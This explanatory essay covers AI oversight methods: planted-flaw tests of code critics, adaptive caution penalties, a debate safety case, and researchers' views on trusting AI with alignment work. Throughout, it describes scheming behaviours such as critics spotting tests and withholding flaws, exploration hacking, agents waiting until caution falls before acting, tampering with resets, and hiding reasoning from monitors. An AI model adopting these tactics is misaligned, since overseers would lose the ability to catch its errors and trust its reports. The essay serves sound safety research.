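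Opposed rewards can make a critic less lenient towards a copy of itself. The single model that Google DeepMind trained in both roles learned to attack its own solutions. But a reward cannot make a critic report a flaw it doesn't recognise. If the model can't spot a login fault in either role, the company needs a reviewer who can spot it or a test that exposes it.

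## What should be shown before people rely on a critic?

Before a company lets programmers approve code because a critic found nothing wrong with it, the company should make specific claims about the critic that a test could prove false. For example, it could claim that the critic misses fewer than 1% of login flaws, then test this by planting login flaws in code changes and counting how many the critic reports. This testing matters more for cases where the critic finds nothing than for its objections, because a programmer can often check an objection directly.

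### Counting planted flaws

Suppose the company plants one flaw in each of 300 changes and the critic reports all 300. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a critic that misses a few flaws can get lucky. If the miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰.

For a miss rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after a test with no misses,

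upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / number of trials.

Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. With 300 trials, one miss raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%. This much testing can be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where 30% of works were flawed and the critic missed 10% of the flawed ones, a work still had a 4.1% chance of being flawed after the critic raised no objection. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance falls to 0.4%.

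The company also has to test the critic on sound changes, so that it can count false objections. It should count a flaw as found only if the critic names that flaw.

The calculation assumes the 300 flaws are independent. A company short of time might write 30 flaws and make ten versions of each by renaming variables. A critic that recognises one version will probably recognise the other nine, so the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. With 30 trials, the upper limit is about 9.5%.

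Rare kinds of flaw have the same problem. If only 15 of the 300 flaws are backdoors, a critic that misses one backdoor in ten has about a one-in-five chance of catching all 15. A company worried mainly about backdoors needs to plant hundreds of them.

Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, and people can plant only the flaws they think of. Suppose 90% of real flaws are of kinds the company planted, and the critic misses 1% of these but half of all the others. Its miss rate in use is then 5.9%, almost six times the 1% measured in the test. The company could also test the critic on old versions of its code, with flaws that its reviewers missed and that were discovered months later. These are more like the fault on line 900. However, the critic may have read about some of them during training, and the test still leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed.

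Researchers worry most about the condition that the critic must not be able to tell a test from real work. Suppose a critic reports every flaw it recognises as planted but withholds half of the others it finds. If it recognises 90% of the planted flaws, it will fail to report about 15 out of 300, and the company will see that something is wrong. If it recognises 99%, it has a 22% chance of a perfect score. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials will expose it.

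The company can look for giveaways by training another model to tell planted flaws from natural ones. If this model does better than guessing, the critic might also be able to tell them apart. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that there are no giveaways, because the critic may be more capable. Mixing the tests into the normal review queue at least removes obvious clues, such as a project that no real user has ever touched.

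Developers can also check the visible reasoning that a critic writes out before its report for signs that it noticed a test. This method is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a critic writes "this looks like a planted bug", developers can still see that it suspected a test, but reasoning that never mentions a test is now weaker evidence that the critic didn't notice one. The institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

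### Limiting the rate of harm

A planted-flaw test measures one version of a critic on one set of problems, and both the critic and the problems change once people start using the critic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to keep adjusting how much weight a system gives its critics' warnings.

In their method, an AI agent considers several actions and scores each by how much it prefers it. One option is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. A group of overseers, which could be small models or simple rules, scores the same actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

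agent's score − λ × penalty,

where a larger λ makes it more cautious. The overseers don't need to agree on what the agent should do, or understand everything it can do. They only need to give unusual actions unusual scores. The drawback is that a score better than the fallback's counts as a difference too, so an excellent action can also receive a penalty.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

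new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the company will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the caution added by one fully harmful action.

Adding up all the updates shows why this limits harm:

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × number of actions).

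Average harm can go far above the target only if λ becomes very large. But once λ is high enough, the system always uses the fallback, and if the fallback is harmless, λ starts to fall. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the system always uses the fallback once λ reaches 2. Average harm then cannot exceed 7.1% over 1,000 actions or 5.2% over 10,000. Over the first 100 actions, the limit is 26%, which is much less useful.

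This holds whatever situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects. Weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to be adversarial. In a second test, which used text-based games that record unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent kept scoring well. In both tests, the rate of violations was close to the chosen target.

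For the login system, the main difficulty is that the company must see the harm after each action. A fault that appears only when two servers' clocks differ may go unnoticed for months, and the system will count that approval as harmless. If half of all harm goes unseen, the method will hold the visible half to 5% and let the total reach 10%. The fallback must also be safe, which it might not be if it delays an urgent security fix. At least one overseer must score the harmful action differently from the fallback. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and no value of λ will rule the action out.

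The guarantee also limits only the average harm rate. An agent planning one disastrous action could behave well until λ was low and then take it. One disaster in 10,000 actions is a harm rate of 0.01%, well within the target.

### A safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a system trained through debate, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where they worked, published an edited version. Their sketch is the most useful guide to what a company would have to show before relying on an adversarial arrangement instead of the critic's good intentions.

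They imagine an AI company that uses the system for its own research. An agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Before they use the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and they accept the paper only if it passes every debate. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

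1. Training has made the debaters nearly as good at the debate game as they could be.
2. Debaters that good give wrong answers in only a small share of cases, ε.
3. The share of wrong answers stays at or below ε while the company uses the system.
4. Wrong answers at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The company can partly measure the debaters' skill by checking whether their rewards have leveled off. But rewards could also level off because training is stuck, or because a debater avoids some winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further searching could gain. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, Buhl and colleagues would take that as some evidence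 that it hadn't been holding back. They strongly expect, though, that a reliable check will need new ways of looking inside models.

Their evidence that training can find near-perfect play at all is weak, because it comes from games so simple that all the possible strategies fit in a table. They describe their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger as "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. Google DeepMind's debate training has since been somewhat encouraging, although it needed a word limit on critiques to stay stable.

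### From winning debates to being right

To connect skill at debate with correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges, or a model imitating them, about each path. Nobody could run this procedure in practice. A developer would need to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as the procedure would, and that those answers are mostly true.

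For the first part, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time and works only for stable arguments. The sketch contains no evidence that arguments about real research questions are stable. If they aren't, the company will be safe but will often get no answer.

Experiments provide little reassurance here. Buhl and colleagues noted that most had tested debates with few levels on the same set of reading questions. Irving added, in a discussion of prover-estimator debate, that later oversight experiments lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Such arguments may therefore be a serious problem even when an experiment of this kind reports none.

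The truth of the answers depends on the people whose judgments settle the debate. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, but mistakes that most people share will not. A developer could check human verdicts against known answers in mathematics, though accuracy there might not carry over to research questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. They suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, and leaving questions about values out of the system's work.

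Even judges who make no mistakes could approve a false conclusion. In the login example, one part of an argument might use "expired" to mean an hour after login by the server's clock, while another part uses it to mean an hour after login by the user's clock. A judge who sees only one part would find nothing wrong with it. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. The researchers hope someone will combine the two methods.

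### Keeping the system honest in use

A model could perform well in training and behave differently once people depend on it, either because it meets unfamiliar questions or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, the company therefore uses debates to judge all of the model's answers and actions while it is in use, and regularly retrains it with the same reward as before. This keeps the model under the same pressure to be right as it was in training.

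This is the easiest of the four claims to support, if the first two hold. The company would need to show that it retrains the model often enough and updates every copy. But retraining helps only after a mistake. Even if it teaches the model not to approve another login change with the wrong clock, it can do nothing about the accounts that attackers have already entered.

### When errors are tolerable

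The sketch relies on Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. The most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, has to be small compared with everything at stake.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to estimate how many bad actions the agent would need to cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage the research. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If one is enough to sabotage the research, the chance of at least one is 63%.

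A scheming agent's errors would not be independent. It could make no mistakes in 99 runs and 100 in the next, and still have the same average of 0.1%. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, and the runs must not build on each other. Resetting the data centre between runs helps, because an agent then cannot leave instructions for its successor. But agents might interfere with the reset, or coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. An agent could also mislead people over a long period with statements that are never quite false, like the critic that reported only the passing tests.

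The researchers deliberately assume that every error has the worst possible consequences, which lets them argue for safety without knowing where the reward fails. But they work through only one threat, research sabotage. They say that two other threats, the agent escaping and malicious code hidden in its output, need their own arguments.

The kind of harm an error causes matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the programmer's critic misses one faulty change in 1,000. If those faults make a page slow to load, users complain, and the company repairs the page and retrains the critic on the example. The damage grows slowly, and each error helps to prevent later ones. But if a fault publishes the key that protects every customer's password, the first error causes nearly all of the harm, and retraining the critic afterwards may be too late to help.

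Testing can't easily fill that gap. To show with 95% confidence that the critic misses fewer than one such fault in a million, the company would need to plant about three million faults and have the critic catch them all. The company would usually do better to make the error less harmful, for example by releasing a change to 1% of users first, or by keeping the key on a machine that the code cannot reach.

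Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a company can no longer correct errors as they happen. They have two early ideas for extending it. The system could check many candidate actions in advance, so that most errors happen before it acts. People may also make fewer errors when the consequences are more severe, in which case the remaining mistakes would matter less. The researchers are not confident in either idea, and think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

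### Can people train a critic to give advice they cannot judge?

The login critic is comparatively easy to assess because the company can plant a flaw and know what the critic should report. Nobody can do that for a critic that judges a plan for controlling AI systems smarter than any person. AI companies have reason to want such a critic. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, they have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems improve themselves.

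Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks this plan fails at its first step. If people cannot tell good arguments about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from bad ones, it is unclear how their approval could train an AI to give good ones. Yudkowsky imagines a grant-making foundation that holds an essay contest on what the foundation gets wrong about the risk from AI. The judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays, and nothing in the training would push it towards advice better than the judges' own opinions.

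A more capable AI makes this worse, because it will find essays that please the judges even more. Adding a critic doesn't obviously help if the judges also decide which criticisms to reward. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, Yudkowsky expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

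Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which studies how to align superhuman AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed with much of the diagnosis. If a Go program trains against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns bad moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A superhuman model trained against human judges could go wrong in the same way. Irving said that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any oversight method works for superhuman AI, and that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution. He also thinks AI companies should slow down now.

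The case for scalable oversight is that people may not need to recognise good advice. The judges in Yudkowsky's contest assess a whole essay, where their prejudices have the most influence. In a well-designed debate, they would settle only a small disputed question, and they might be right about most such questions even if they would be wrong about the essay. This answers Yudkowsky only if people's errors on the small questions are not all biased the same way, which is why Buhl and colleagues worry so much about shared mistakes.

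Irving also hopes that training can reinforce good behaviour. If a model is close enough to honest when it reaches human level, it could help supervise its own further training and stay honest. If it is too far from honest, or the training method is wrong, each round could make it worse. Resolution wants to work out in advance which methods keep a model honest and which make it worse, partly with mathematical models. Irving expects AI to speed up that theoretical work because a computer can check a proof. People would still need to judge whether a mathematical model of superhuman AI left out something important, because checking the proof can't establish that.

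### Handing over the work in steps

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues that people need to build AI agents that are only slightly more capable than humans and can safely take over the research, rather than solve the problem of superhuman AI themselves. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he gives the example of AI copies of Yudkowsky. If people could trust one copy to do three months of work, many copies together might do what one would do in six months. Each generation could then check and train a slightly more capable one. A varied group of copies would probably go wrong in different ways and might notice each other's mistakes.

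Before handing anything over, Clymer would want evidence that the agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way until they finish the job. People could add evidence that the agents cannot get around the controls placed on them, and that more research under human supervision would bring little further benefit. In reply to Yudkowsky, Clymer says people should train the agents to improve their own opinions as careful people do, rather than to repeat human opinions about alignment, and should check whether the agents change their minds sensibly when they see new evidence.

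This differs from the essay contest, because a person who doesn't know the right conclusion about a safety plan could still notice that an agent ignored a failed experiment. But the judges in the contest were wrong about what counts as reasonable. If the people checking the agents share that weakness, they will approve agents that reason badly in the same way.

Other objections concern the chain. Some work has to happen in order, so many researchers working for three months each cannot always do what one researcher does in six. Each handover also loses whatever the notes leave out. Clymer replied that the copies were only an illustration and that the agents would probably find more efficient methods. But every generation must still preserve the safety of the one before, and estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest that these chains can fail often.

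Clymer is more optimistic about catching an agent that only pretends to be aligned. Such an agent might plan to do its six-month tasks properly and then betray people when they ask it to create its successor. That plan might be detectable in what the agent writes or in the model's internal workings. The December report from the UK AI Security Institute makes it harder to count on detecting the plan in what the agent writes.

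People can rely on a critic for some tasks before they rely on it for others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes deferring to AI fully on some tasks while keeping controls on others, and predicts that this will matter well before anyone defers to AI on everything. After testing a critic thoroughly on login flaws, for example, people could rely on it when it reports none, while continuing to review its opinion of a new security design.

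### Where Leike and Christiano stand

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a goal similar to Clymer's. He doesn't think people are ready to align AI systems smarter than themselves. But Transformer reports that he thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust to do it well more than they trust themselves. He also thinks leading models are becoming more aligned with each version.

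This lowers the target considerably. Human experts can still follow the work of a human-level model, and the company can compare it with the work of its best researchers. Anthropic's experiment with nine Claude agents was a partial step toward this, but it had a clear score, which much alignment research lacks.

Leike admitted in January that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about a far more capable system working independently. Greenblatt said that training can already discourage a model from pointing out faults in its own work, because doing so lowers its reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that it hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked. A model like this has the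 knowledge to be a good critic, but people can't count on it to report problems without being asked.

Christiano believes that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, but he is still pessimistic about people's ability to control superhuman AI. He expects fixing reward hacking and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of giving people that control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superhuman AI within a year if development continues at its current pace, and wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets.

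His position fits the claim about evaluation if time is short. A grader good enough for the next model may not be good enough for the one after, and developers may have only months to notice.

### The question that divides them

Despite their different forecasts, none of these researchers thinks that today's methods are known to work for superhuman AI, and all of them expect a model to exploit a judge it can fool. They disagree mainly about whether an AI that reasons well and honestly on work people can check will do the same on work they can't. If it does, Clymer and Leike have a way to begin, and people's inability to judge the final advice matters much less. Otherwise, good results on checkable work are weak evidence about the advice, and Yudkowsky's essay contest is a fair picture of what training would produce.

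The evidence is mixed on whether good behaviour carries over to new tasks. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. In later experiments by other researchers, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators, so bad behaviour can spread well beyond the task that taught it. Irving also described recent work at OpenAI in which good behaviour spread similarly. He remembers disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, around 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew. Irving trusted this less because none of the training data would come from the superhuman range.

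Researchers could test part of the question now by choosing a field in which experts know the answers but most people hold a mistaken view, and training a model to give advice using only verdicts from people who hold that view. Some of the training should follow Yudkowsky's contest, in which people judge each complete answer, and some should use debate, in which they judge small disputed points. Experts would then grade the advice. If neither method produced better advice than the judges' own opinions, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's argument, even at human level. If debate produced much better advice, that would support Irving's hope that people can judge the parts of an argument when they would misjudge the whole. Because the test relies on experts to grade the advice, it could not show what happens once the model knows more than they do.
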